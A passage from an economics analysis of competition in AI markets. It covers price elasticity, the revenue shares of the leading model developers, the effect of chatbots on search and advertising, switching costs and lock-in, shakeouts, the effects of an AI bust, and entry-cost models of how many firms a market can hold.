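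Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, reached a similar view with another method. Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and cheap products and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78, though this rises to 1.10 under a different assumption about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter. Lisk also found, more robustly, that when a product's price rises, its customers switch to products of the same type, open or proprietary, about 15 times as readily as to the other type. The sales a cheap open model takes from rivals may therefore come mostly from other open models, with little effect on the large proprietary developers.

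If prices were the only thing changing, spending on AI models might well be shrinking. At an elasticity of 0.6, a thousandfold price cut would raise use 63 times and reduce spending by 94 per cent. This calculation is too mechanical to be a forecast, because demand is likely to respond more in the long run, once companies have had time to redesign their work around cheap AI. But it shows how much of the growth in spending must come from something other than lower prices.

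Much of the market's growth seems to come from better models and new uses. On OpenRouter, the price of any given level of quality fell sharply during 2025. The average price customers paid still stayed roughly level, at about $1 per million input tokens, as they kept moving to more capable models. Lisk found that weekly usage there also tripled in the 27 weeks to February 2026. This kind of growth helps an entrant whose model is as good as the newest ones, but the market for last year's quality may shrink even as the overall market grows.

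### Revenue and shares in 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) combines the two companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in less than eight months of 2026. Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). In late November, the analyst's newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put OpenAI's at about $70 billion.

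| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 70% |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | 38% |
| Autumn 2026 | $70 billion | $81 billion | 46% |

OpenAI is the clearest example in AI of a leader whose sales grew while its share fell. Between the end of 2025 and August, its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue fell from 70 to 38 per cent, but its own revenue nearly doubled. In a market fixed at $30 billion, the same fall in share would have cut its sales by almost half. Anthropic may still have taken some sales from OpenAI, which might have grown even faster without it.

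It is uncertain how long the growth will last. Anthropic warns in its filing with the US securities regulator that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

Consumer chatbots show a similar pattern. ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than any earlier app, but around the same time its market share fell below 50 per cent for the first time, according to ZDNet Korea's *역대 최단 10억명 챗GPT, 1년 만에 점유율 절반 흔들렸다* (2026). Google's chief executive said its Gemini app also had a billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Many new chatbot users in this period went to a platform incumbent. The first leader's share can therefore fall while the large technology companies gain share.

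The most optimistic collection of figures is in *Generative AI*, a November 2026 report by the consultancy RBB Economics. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, commissioned it. RBB finds the evidence consistent with effective competition and prefers vigilance to broad early regulation. CCIA's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to look closely at what each number measures.

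Startups took about 63 per cent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 per cent the year before, according to a summary of the report by CCIA (2026). At least ten AI products now each bring in more than $1 billion a year. These figures are the summary's best evidence that entrants can win a large part of new demand. The incumbents' share fell from 64 to 37 per cent, but their sales would still have risen if the market grew by more than 73 per cent that year.

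On OpenRouter, a large gateway for developers, the combined share of usage held by the three biggest American model developers fell from about 72 per cent in June 2025 to 29 per cent a year later. Their usage would still have risen if the gateway's total grew more than 2.5 times, and it grew by more than that in a period of just over half a year. Usage also differs from revenue, because a low-priced model can process enormous amounts of text and earn little. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose several times over during the same twelve months.

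CCIA also reports that 78 per cent of companies use at least two families of models, and that the leader on a well-known coding leaderboard changed 13 times in 22 months. The 78 per cent figure probably overstates how freely customers move, since many firms on Azure used several models but relied almost entirely on one. The leaderboard changes show that no developer keeps a technical lead for long, but not how many of the leading firms are new. Demirer and colleagues counted no new closed-model developer on OpenRouter between April and December 2025.

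### User time

Sensor Tower (2026), a company that measures app use, projected in June that the time people spend on generative AI apps worldwide would more than double in a year. Some of that time may replace slower work by hand, but the rest has to come from television, social media, other apps or sleep. Chatbots are therefore a growing market within the nearly fixed market for people's time, and the firms that lose from their growth may be far outside the AI industry.

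Search engines are the obvious rivals that might lose business to AI products. Two research teams tested whether they do, using data from Comscore, which records the web browsing of a large panel of Americans. The teams seemed to reach opposite answers.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 people who took up a chatbot between November 2022 and October 2023. They counted someone as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks of use. They compared adopters with people who had not yet adopted but later did, which helps to rule out differences in how much people like new technology. Little changed for about 20 weeks. From week 20 to week 47, adopters made about seven fewer searches a week than they otherwise would have, a fall of 21.7 per cent. Google searches fell by 31.5 per cent.

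The same people loaded 44 per cent fewer pages outside the 1,000 most visited websites, while their use of the top 1,000 did not change measurably. They also saw far fewer adverts, and the drop was mainly in display ads on web pages. The number of ads they saw next to Google's search results did not fall significantly, which suggests that advertisers would not have paid much for most of the lost searches. All these estimates are imprecise. For total searches, the plausible range is from almost no change to a fall of more than 40 per cent.

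In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used the same definition of adoption for 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. They found that adopters then visited more different websites, and that their searches rose briefly before falling back. In a second dataset, from browser software that 308 volunteers installed from May 2025, only about 8 per cent of chatbot users' browsing sessions included a chatbot. People visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine, compared with 17.1 in sessions with search alone. These findings suggest that people use chatbots in addition to search.

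The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gholami and colleagues tracked adopters for 12 weeks, and the fall in searches that Padilla and colleagues found did not begin until about week 20. People may use a chatbot alongside search at first and replace some searches only once they trust it. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can visit more websites while loading fewer pages on them. Gholami and colleagues also point out that people may take up a chatbot when they face a complicated task, such as comparing products or planning something, that would increase their browsing anyway. The study with the longer follow-up deserves more weight on whether chatbots take business from search.

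Both groups of Comscore adopters started before Google put AI summaries above its ordinary results, so neither study is conclusive about what has happened since. Xinhua reported that Google's search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company credited its investment in AI. Google seems to have more than made up for any searches it lost to chatbots.

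### Advertising budgets

Advertising pays for most search and social media, and many people regard it as the classic example of a fixed market. In 1972 the communications scholar Maxwell McCombs proposed a "principle of relative constancy". He found that American consumers and advertisers together had spent a fairly stable share of national income on mass media since 1929. A new medium such as television therefore grew largely by taking spending from older ones.

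The best-known long series for advertising alone comes from Robert Coen, a forecaster at the agency McCann-Erickson. By his figures, US advertising was about 2.2 per cent of national output in 1960, 1.7 per cent in 1975, 2.4 per cent in 2000 and 1.9 per cent in 2007. That share varied little given how much the media changed over the period. Companies seem to set advertising budgets as a rough percentage of sales, which would keep the share fairly stable.

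Advertising's "roughly constant" share of the economy can still vary a lot. It rose by about 40 per cent between 1975 and 2000, was much lower during the Second World War, and differs widely between countries. A new medium can also bring in new advertisers, such as a small shop that could never afford television but can spend $50 on search ads. Some growth only reflects how spending is classified. Few statisticians count a food company's payment to a supermarket for a better shelf as advertising, but they usually count a payment for a better position on a shopping website.

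Money can also leave advertising altogether. The Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $9 billion in 2020. Google and Facebook took much of the lost revenue, but some of it disappeared when websites such as Craigslist let people post small ads for free.

If national income grows 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, advertising spending that stays a constant share of it also grows 5 per cent. Advertising then resembles the slow-growing market in which an entrant with two years of cash must win almost all the new demand or take sales from incumbents. A chatbot company that relies on advertising revenue should expect much more resistance than one that sells subscriptions to companies that had none before.

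AI does not yet seem to have taken advertising from Google, the largest incumbent. Google's revenue from search and related services was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 per cent more than a year earlier, Xinhua reported. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over nine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8 per cent and the price per click 4 per cent. Google also showed 14 per cent fewer ads on partner sites, so the growth probably came from its own pages. This revenue grew much faster than national income usually does. If total advertising kept roughly its historical share of national income, other media must have lost part of what Google gained.

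### Growing and fixed markets by layer

The picture differs from one layer of the industry to the next, and sometimes between two ways of measuring the same layer.

| Market | Growing, fixed or uncertain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Growing in money, uncertain in units | Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes), but factories need time to add supply |
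| Cloud computing | Growing | Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year (Xinhua) |
| The newest AI models | Growing | The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to about $150 billion during 2026 (You and Bye; Parekh) |
| Models of a given quality | Uncertain, possibly shrinking in money | Prices fell up to a thousandfold, and the market's elasticity is probably below 1 (Demirer and colleagues) |
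| Business applications | Growing | Startups' share of revenue rose from 36% to 63%, and at least ten AI products earn over $1 billion a year (CCIA) |
| Time spent with chatbots | Growing, within a nearly fixed total | Projected to more than double in a year (Sensor Tower) |
| Search | Growing | Google's search revenue rose 12% (Xinhua), although early chatbot adopters searched about a fifth less (Padilla and colleagues) |
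| Visits to smaller websites | Uncertain | Adopters loaded 44% fewer pages outside the top 1,000 sites (Padilla and colleagues) but visited more different sites in the first 12 weeks (Gholami and colleagues) |
| Advertising as a whole | Close to fixed as a share of national income | Between 1.7% and 2.4% of US output in Coen's figures for selected years from 1960 to 2007 |

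## What happens to competition when growth slows

Most AI markets are growing now, but growth slows once most potential buyers have chosen a supplier. After that, competition depends largely on how high those buyers' switching costs have become.

### Charging old customers or winning new ones

A firm with attached customers faces a trade-off whenever it sets a price. A high price earns more from the customers it already has, while a low price wins buyers who have not committed to a seller. In his essays *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), Klemperer describes this as a choice between harvesting old customers and investing in new ones.

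Suppose an AI writing service has 100 attached customers, spends $10 a year to supply each customer, and has to charge everyone the same price. The attached customers will pay up to $30 a year before they switch, but new buyers will pay no more than $15. A new customer has a three in four chance of staying for a second year, when the firm can charge $30 and earn $20, so the second year is worth $15 on average. If the firm charges $30 now, it earns $2,000 from its attached customers and wins no new ones. If it charges $15, it earns $500 from its attached customers, but each new customer brings in an average of $20 over two years.

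| New buyers this year | Profit at $30 | Profit at $15 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $500 | $30 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $900 | $30 |
| 75 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Either |
| 150 | $2,000 | $3,500 | $15 |

When there are 150 new buyers a year, the firm charges $15 to attract them, and its attached customers pay that price too. When the number of new buyers falls to 20, the firm doubles its price, although its costs are the same and no rival has left.

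*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this research, gives the general version as V = π + δW(σ). V is what the firm is worth, π is this year's profit, σ is the number of customers it has at the end of the year, W is what it will be worth next year with that many customers, and δ is the value today of a dollar next year. The best price is the one at which a small increase would add as much to π as it takes away from δW. Growth usually makes an extra customer today more valuable, so it lowers the price. A high interest rate reduces δ and raises the price.

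Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-period Competition with Switching Costs*, studied two firms that compete indefinitely while new customers arrive and some old ones leave. They found that switching costs raise both prices and profits. In their model, the long-run price is lower when the market grows faster and when individual customers leave the market sooner.

Because of turnover, a fixed market can still have plenty of uncommitted buyers. An exam-preparation software company may have the same number of students every year, but nearly all of them are new, while a payroll software company may keep the same clients for a decade. Slow growth should therefore raise prices much more for payroll software than for exam-preparation software.

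Firms charge low prices while a market is growing partly because they expect to charge the same customers more later. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly makes up for the later overcharge. Klemperer reports that in most richer models customers pay more in total, partly because firms stop competing hard for one another's attached customers. He acknowledges that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though a laboratory experiment was consistent with this result.

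### When an incumbent leaves new buyers to entrants

The same trade-off can help entrants when growth slows. An incumbent that charges its old customers $30 loses anyone who will pay only $15. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro modeled an extreme case in 1988, with one attached customer and one new customer in each period. The firm with the attached customer charges a high price, its rival wins the new customer, and the two firms then swap roles.

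In the writing-service example, suppose an entrant has costs of $12 per customer, compared with the incumbent's $10. It can still sell to new buyers at $15, earning $3 from each in the first year. If three in four stay and pay $30 in the second year, it earns another $13.50 on average per original buyer. If the business costs $825 to set up, the entrant needs 50 new buyers to recover that cost.

With 20 new buyers a year, the incumbent doesn't compete for them, but there are too few to support the entrant. With 60, the entrant gets them all, because the incumbent still earns more by charging $30. With 150, the incumbent cuts its price and the entrant has to compete for them. If that competition forced the incumbent's price down to $12, it would need about 106 new buyers a year to make the cut worthwhile, so the range of growth rates at which the entrant gets all the new buyers would be slightly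 wider. Entry is easiest in this example when growth is moderate, with enough new buyers to support the entrant but too few to make a price cut worthwhile for the incumbent.

Farrell and Klemperer similarly distinguish small entrants from large ones. Switching costs often make it easy for a firm, even one somewhat less efficient than the incumbent, to enter on a small scale and sell only to unattached buyers, but they make large-scale entry hard because the entrant must win customers who already have a supplier. Both Klemperer's essays and the survey mention that switching costs do particular damage when an entrant must reach minimum viable scale in a market that isn't growing quickly. New buyers may also avoid such an entrant if they suspect it will fail and force them to switch again.

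Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, found that an incumbent's large customer base deters entry by leaving the entrant few customers to win. A small customer base can also deter entry, because an incumbent with few existing customers to profit from will respond aggressively. An incumbent that expects an entrant may therefore set its price either lower or higher than it would without the threat of entry.

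All this assumes that the incumbent charges old and new customers the same price. If it can offer newcomers a discount, it can compete for them while still charging existing customers a high price. Farrell and Klemperer cite NAPP, a British drug company that charged hospitals less than a tenth of its price for prescriptions outside them. Patients who started on a drug in hospital often stayed on it at home, and in 2001 the UK's Office of Fair Trading found that rivals had great difficulty entering the hospital market. An AI developer that negotiates each contract with a large company can also offer new customers a lower price. This is harder with a chatbot subscription that has one public price, although free trials give new customers a temporary discount.

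### When early users settle the market

Switching costs by themselves tend to make market shares more equal. The larger firm has more locked-in customers to profit from, so it charges more and loses share. In Beggs and Klemperer's model, shares return quickly to a stable split. Network effects tend to make shares less equal, because the larger firm's product is more valuable to the next buyer.

Growth can weaken an established network by adding people who have never joined it. Suppose a messaging service has 100 users, each of whom gets 50 cents a year in value from every other user. A new service can't exchange messages with it but, apart from the value of other users, is worth $20 a year more to each user. A newcomer would get $50 a year from the old service, so the new one is worth joining only if it has at least 60 users. If all newcomers choose the new service, its users are worse off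 than they would be on the old one for six years if ten people arrive each year, but for only one year if 60 do.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, analysed this problem. The first people to move to a better product bear most of the burden of being cut off from everyone else, so too few may move, which they call excess inertia. But people who move also don't count the loss to those they leave behind, so users may abandon an old product too readily. Katz and Shapiro (1992), in *Product Introduction with Network Externalities*, likewise found conditions under which markets move too quickly to new, incompatible technologies. A large installed base therefore gives an incumbent some protection, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep its users.

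Before any product has many users, a few early choices can matter a great deal. The economist Brian Arthur showed this in 1989 with a model in which users arrive one at a time and choose between two products. Suppose half of them prefer product A by $10, half prefer product B by $10, and each earlier user of a product adds $1 to its value. While the products have similar numbers of users, everyone picks their own favourite. Once A is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so B gains no more users. If users arrive in random order, one product gets that far ahead after 121 users on average. This average is the same whether the market eventually has a thousand users or a million. Reaching it takes about a year if ten users arrive each month, and a few days if a thousand do.

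Fast growth therefore helps entrants against an old network but shortens the time a new market stays open. Firms know this, so they compete hardest for the first users. Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep entrants out permanently, because users have already chosen by the time the price goes back up. Competition for early users can also lead to a good outcome if the firm with the better long-term product can afford the deepest discounts.

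Compatibility makes tipping less likely. If users of one messaging service can write to users of another, neither service gains much from being larger. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) found that firms with customer bases of similar size choose to make their products compatible, provided network effects are not too strong. If one firm pulls ahead and ends compatibility, the smaller one cuts its price to catch up, which can restore compatibility and prevent dominance.

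### How attached AI customers are

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and writer Akash Kapur think the AI market is moving from easy switching between suppliers towards lock-in. In *Up the Stack* (August 2026), they argued that customers can currently switch models with little trouble because at least three developers offer models of similar quality, public benchmarks make them easy to compare, and routing software removes most of the work of changing supplier. In such a market, competition should push the price of using a model down to the cost of running it.

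Slower growth would make it harder for developers to recover their investment. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back in five years at a net profit margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need yearly revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. Developers therefore have a strong motive to sell products that customers cannot easily leave, such as assistants that remember their users or software agents that work inside a company.

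Memory is the simplest case. A chatbot that has kept a year of conversations and documents can help with a project without the user explaining it again. If a worker whose time is worth $40 an hour would need ten hours to rebuild that context elsewhere, the switching cost is $400, or 20 months of a $20-a-month subscription. A good export tool could cut this to almost nothing. Users can also become attached to a particular model, and that attachment is harder to transfer. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who liked its tone protested until the company brought it back.

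Personal agents may create larger switching costs because they act through a user's other accounts. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. In October, Meta's chief executive said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA. These are the uncommitted early users the theory describes, and they are choosing agents quickly.

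In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) presents the findings of a report by the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly. He counts 29 Google products connected with Google's assistant and 18 Microsoft products connected with Copilot, and many of these products also steer people towards their owner's other services. He fears that people could come to shop, read news and deal with government through one or a few agents, whose owners could then charge merchants high commissions. The counts show which companies have an advantage in distribution, but they do not measure how hard it is for users to leave, and most of these agents are only months old, so there has been little time to find out.

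A third kind of attachment forms when companies build AI into their daily work. Narayanan and Kapur's most striking example is the "digital worker", an agent that belongs to a team and learns how it operates. They cite Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major developer. An agent that has absorbed knowledge nobody wrote down could become, in their words, "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". They also give reasons to doubt that companies will be locked in. Most company data sits with established software suppliers such as Salesforce and SAP, large customers can insist on the right to move their data as a condition of signing, and open standards may keep agents interchangeable. If lock-in develops, it may benefit Microsoft more than OpenAI or Anthropic, since Microsoft already supplies the software in which many of these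 agents would work.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled how a developer might build this kind of attachment. They consider a customer that adapts an incumbent's AI model for its own users, gains experience with it, and later has the chance to switch to an entrant's. If experience makes little difference, the incumbent charges a high fee from the start and lets the customer leave. If experience matters more, the incumbent keeps the high fee but releases less technical information, which makes the entrant's model harder to adopt. If experience matters a great deal, the incumbent charges a low fee at first, so that the customer uses the model heavily and later has good reason to stay. The incumbent finds it harder to keep customers who can take their experience with them to another model.

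Low AI prices are consistent both with customers switching easily and with companies trying to lock them in. Changes in market share are hard to interpret too. OpenAI's loss of share to Anthropic in 2026 doesn't prove that customers move freely, because the figures would look the same if OpenAI had kept all its customers and Anthropic had won more of the new ones. Usage data from OpenRouter is better evidence, but it covers developers who chose a service designed to make switching easy, and most companies that use several models rely almost entirely on one.

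The evidence for network effects in AI is weaker than the evidence for switching costs. A chatbot does not become much more useful to one person because a friend has the same one. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots did not become popular, and Narayanan and Kapur judge that Claude has too few plugins to hold customers. They think a loop in which users' data improves a product and attracts more users could still develop among business customers. Most companies have so far refused to share their data, but one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the loop.

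If this remains true, slower growth should raise prices for attached customers and create some openings for small entrants, while the market would be less likely to tip into monopoly. Personal agents are the most likely exception. If shops and airlines start designing their services for the most popular agent, each new user will make that agent more useful to its other users.

### Fewer firms while sales still rise

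The number of firms can fall long before growth stops. The economist Steven Klepper counted 274 American carmakers in 1909, fewer than 50 by the late 1920s and nine in 1941. Yet car production rose from about 124,000 in 1909 to about 4.5 million in 1929. Economists call such a collapse in the number of producers a shakeout.

The number of firms is total sales divided by the average firm's sales, so it falls whenever the average firm grows faster than the market. The average carmaker produced about 450 cars in 1909 and at least 90,000 twenty years later.

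Klepper explained in 1996 why large firms might keep pulling ahead. An improvement that saves $10 a car is worth $4,500 a year to a firm that makes 450 cars, and $900,000 to one that makes 90,000. The larger firm can therefore pay for more improvements. These lower its costs and let it expand further. As prices fall, newcomers find it harder to start small. Early entrants have an advantage simply because they have had longer to grow.

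Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald (1994) gave a different explanation, using the American tyre industry. In their account, many small firms enter after an invention, and a later technical advance makes large-scale production much cheaper. Firms that master the advance expand, the price falls, and the other firms leave. For tyres, they pointed to the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine that made mixing rubber much quicker.

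Neither explanation depends on sales slowing down. Demand for cars and tyres grew enormously, but surviving firms supplied nearly all the growth. Buyers also did well for a long time, as the price of Ford's Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. The danger to buyers comes later, when the few surviving firms have little new demand to compete for and no newcomer can match their costs.

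Some industries avoid a shakeout. The number of American laser producers kept rising for decades, apparently because surgeons, factories and telephone companies needed different lasers, and a firm that led in one type had little advantage in another. If one general AI model is the best choice for nearly every task, AI may have a shakeout, as the car industry did. If law firms, hospitals and game studios need different models, the market may support many more developers. The number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter had stopped rising by April 2025, even though usage was growing fast. That looks more like the car industry, but the number of open-model developers was still rising.

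### What an AI bust would do

Firms fail in a shakeout because rivals have become more efficient, whereas in a bust they fail because money runs out, and good firms can fail along with bad ones. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

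Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1992 that when a whole industry is in trouble, the firms best able to use a bankrupt company's assets are usually short of cash themselves. In such a downturn, an AI developer worth $10 billion in good times might sell for $1 billion to the only bidder that could still pay. Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their profits outside AI models, so they are likely to be among the bidders. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that the largest technology companies have enough money to bear short-term losses for long-term gains.

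A shortage of cash can also lead firms to raise prices. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein, which found that the American supermarket chains with the tightest finances raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. They needed money immediately, even if higher prices lost them customers later. An AI developer in the same position would probably end its discounts and charge its attached customers more, and a richer incumbent could then pick up those who left.

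The railway comparison supports part of Wheeler's argument. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that the crash following the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than a hundred American railways and began a five-year depression. A historian interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson traces most of the busts of that period, including those of the 1880s and 1890s, to trouble in the railways. Tiarsmith also reports a Brookings projection that AI construction will take up a larger share of the economy than the railway boom did.

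However, the crash of 1873 did not leave a few companies in control of the railways. The American network grew from about 70,000 miles of track to more than 170,000 over the next twenty years, and rival lines fought repeated price wars. Bankrupt railways usually kept running, and once a court had reduced their debts they could undercut railways that were still paying theirs. Lasting consolidation came after the crash of 1893, when construction had slowed and bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged failed lines into large systems. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track. The railway comparison therefore supports Wheeler's warning best if an AI bust comes near the end of the industry's growth. If the bust comes earlier, new demand could bring new entrants.

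AI companies may also be less durable than railways. A railway's track remains after the company fails, but an AI developer's best researchers can leave within weeks, and its models and chips soon become outdated. A bankrupt developer would therefore be a much weaker competitor than a bankrupt railway, and its owners would have more reason to sell quickly to an incumbent.

Much also depends on whether the incumbents would have money to spend. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others. Financing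 is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on its chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses an investment and a customer.

The Bank's concern is financial stability, but its warning also matters for concentration. Heavy borrowing makes a bust more likely and more severe, which strengthens Wheeler's case, but it could also leave some of the firms he expects to buy their rivals cutting costs and repaying debt instead. The most likely buyers are incumbents with little debt and large profits from other businesses, so a bust might leave fewer strong firms than there are dominant ones today.

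The economist Brad DeLong expects a bust to help competition more than it hurts it. In *The AI Bubble's Most Likely Endgame* (2025), he argues that AI is "unlikely to mint new platform monopolies" and that the boom will leave behind cheap infrastructure and useful open software. Something like this happened after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. Narayanan and Kapur report that investors lost about $2 trillion, while most of the benefit went to businesses that used the new capacity. Video and social media companies grew by using cheap bandwidth on networks they had not paid to build.

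Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* is less hopeful, because the companies that own AI infrastructure have far more control over what others build on it than railway or fibre owners did. It describes open models as a possible exception. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it after its developer goes bankrupt, and no incumbent can buy back the copies. An entrant could start from such a model at little cost, but without new funding, someone else would have to pay for the next version.

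## Rising development costs and the number of firms a market can hold

The number of companies that can afford to develop the next version of a product depends on the development cost and on how much buyers will spend. Economists often start with a simple model in which N identical firms sell the same product, buyers spend a fixed total S on it whatever the price, and each firm has to pay an entry cost F before it can sell anything.

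Each firm chooses how much to produce, knowing that extra output will lower the price. If a firm with 1/N of the market produces 1 per cent more, total output rises by 1/N per cent and the price falls by the same percentage. The firm stops expanding when the extra revenue just covers the extra running cost. At that point its margin, the gap between price and running cost, is 1/N of the price. With six firms, the margin is a sixth of the price.

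Each firm has sales of S/N, so it earns S/N × 1/N = S/N² before paying the entry cost. New firms enter as long as this is more than F, and entry stops when S/N² = F. The number of firms is then:

N = √(S/F)

S and F have to cover the same period. The table below uses invented yearly figures.

| Sales | Entry cost | Firms | Margin | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6 billion | $100 million | 6 | 17% | 1,667 |
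| $14.4 billion | $100 million | 12 | 8% | 833 |
| $14.4 billion | $400 million | 6 | 17% | 1,667 |
| $14.4 billion | $900 million | 4 | 25% | 2,500 |
| $3.6 billion | $900 million | 2 | 50% | 5,000 |

When sales quadruple and the entry cost stays the same, the number of firms only doubles, because entry lowers margins and each firm then needs more sales to cover F. If the entry cost also quadruples, the number of firms doesn't change. If it rises ninefold, the number falls by a third. The same rise in a fixed market would leave room for only two firms. Rising development costs are therefore more dangerous in a fixed market than in a growing one.

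### Evidence from small towns

Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied how the number of firms changes with market size in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991). They counted the doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in each of 202 isolated towns in the western United States. They had no data on costs or profits, so they reasoned that if towns of a certain size usually have two plumbers but not three, a third could not make a living there. From this they estimated the population needed to support a given number of firms.

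| | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 880 | 3,490 | 5,780 | 7,720 | 9,140 |
| Pharmacists | 530 | 2,120 | 5,040 | 7,670 | 9,390 |
| Plumbers | 1,430 | 3,020 | 4,530 | 6,200 | 7,470 |
| Tyre dealers | 490 | 1,780 | 3,410 | 4,740 | 6,100 |

If a second firm did not make competition any tougher, a market would need twice as many people to support two firms as to support one. Two plumbers need only slightly more than twice the population that one needs. But two doctors need four times as many people as one, which suggests that competition reduces what each doctor earns per patient.

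In the simple model, the population needed per firm doubles with the second firm, rises by half with the third and by a third with the fourth. Pharmacists follow this pattern closely up to the third firm. By the fifth firm, the population needed per firm has almost stopped rising in all four trades, so from then on the number of firms grows roughly in proportion to the town's population. Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that most of the increase in competition comes with the second or third firm. The evidence is indirect, since later entrants might also need more customers because their costs are higher.

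If competition among AI developers works as it does among small-town pharmacies, whether a market can hold three developers rather than one matters much more than whether it can hold ten rather than five. But opening a pharmacy costs about the same in a town of 2,000 people as in one of 9,000, whereas AI developers may spend more on their models when they expect a larger market.

### Costs that firms raise themselves

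In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished sunk costs that technology sets from sunk costs that firms raise to outdo each other. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, but spending twice as much on the plant would not make the salt worth more to buyers. As the salt market grows, it has room for more plants, and concentration can fall very low.

A soft-drinks company can make buyers willing to pay more by advertising, and a drug company can do it through research. This spending is more worthwhile in a larger market, because the company can spread it over more sales. If such a market grew tenfold and filled with small firms, one of them could spend far more than the others on advertising or research, win a large share of buyers and earn the money back. Its rivals would have to match its spending or leave, so a market can grow without becoming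 less concentrated.

Sutton also showed this in a version of the simple model in which firms choose their quality. Let β be the percentage by which a firm's development cost must rise to make its product worth 1 per cent more to buyers. In equilibrium, the last 1 per cent of quality must bring in as much profit as it costs. It brings in 1 per cent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³, and it costs β per cent of F. Since F equals S/N², the size of the market cancels out:

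N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

A β of 1 gives two firms, 4.5 gives four and 16.2 gives ten, whether the market is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. If sales quadruple, each firm quadruples its development spending and the number of firms stays the same. The more value extra spending adds to a product, the fewer firms the market can hold.

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could have low concentration where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, but even large markets stayed fairly concentrated where firms advertised heavily.

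The argument works only if quality comes mainly from development spending rather than from spending more on each unit. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel tested this in *Product Quality and Market Size* (2010), using restaurants and daily newspapers in American metropolitan areas. A restaurant improves its meals mostly by spending more on each one. A newspaper improves by hiring reporters, who cost the same whether it sells 10,000 copies or a million. Larger cities had many more restaurants, with a wider range of quality, and each restaurant kept a small share of the market. Larger cities had better newspapers, judged by measures such as length and staff size, but not many more of them.

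Training an AI model, like writing a newspaper's articles, costs the same however many people use the result. But some improvements also raise the cost of each answer, as when a model reasons for longer before replying. Like better ingredients in a restaurant, which raise the cost of each meal, these improvements leave more room for cheaper rivals.

### Are costs or sales rising faster?

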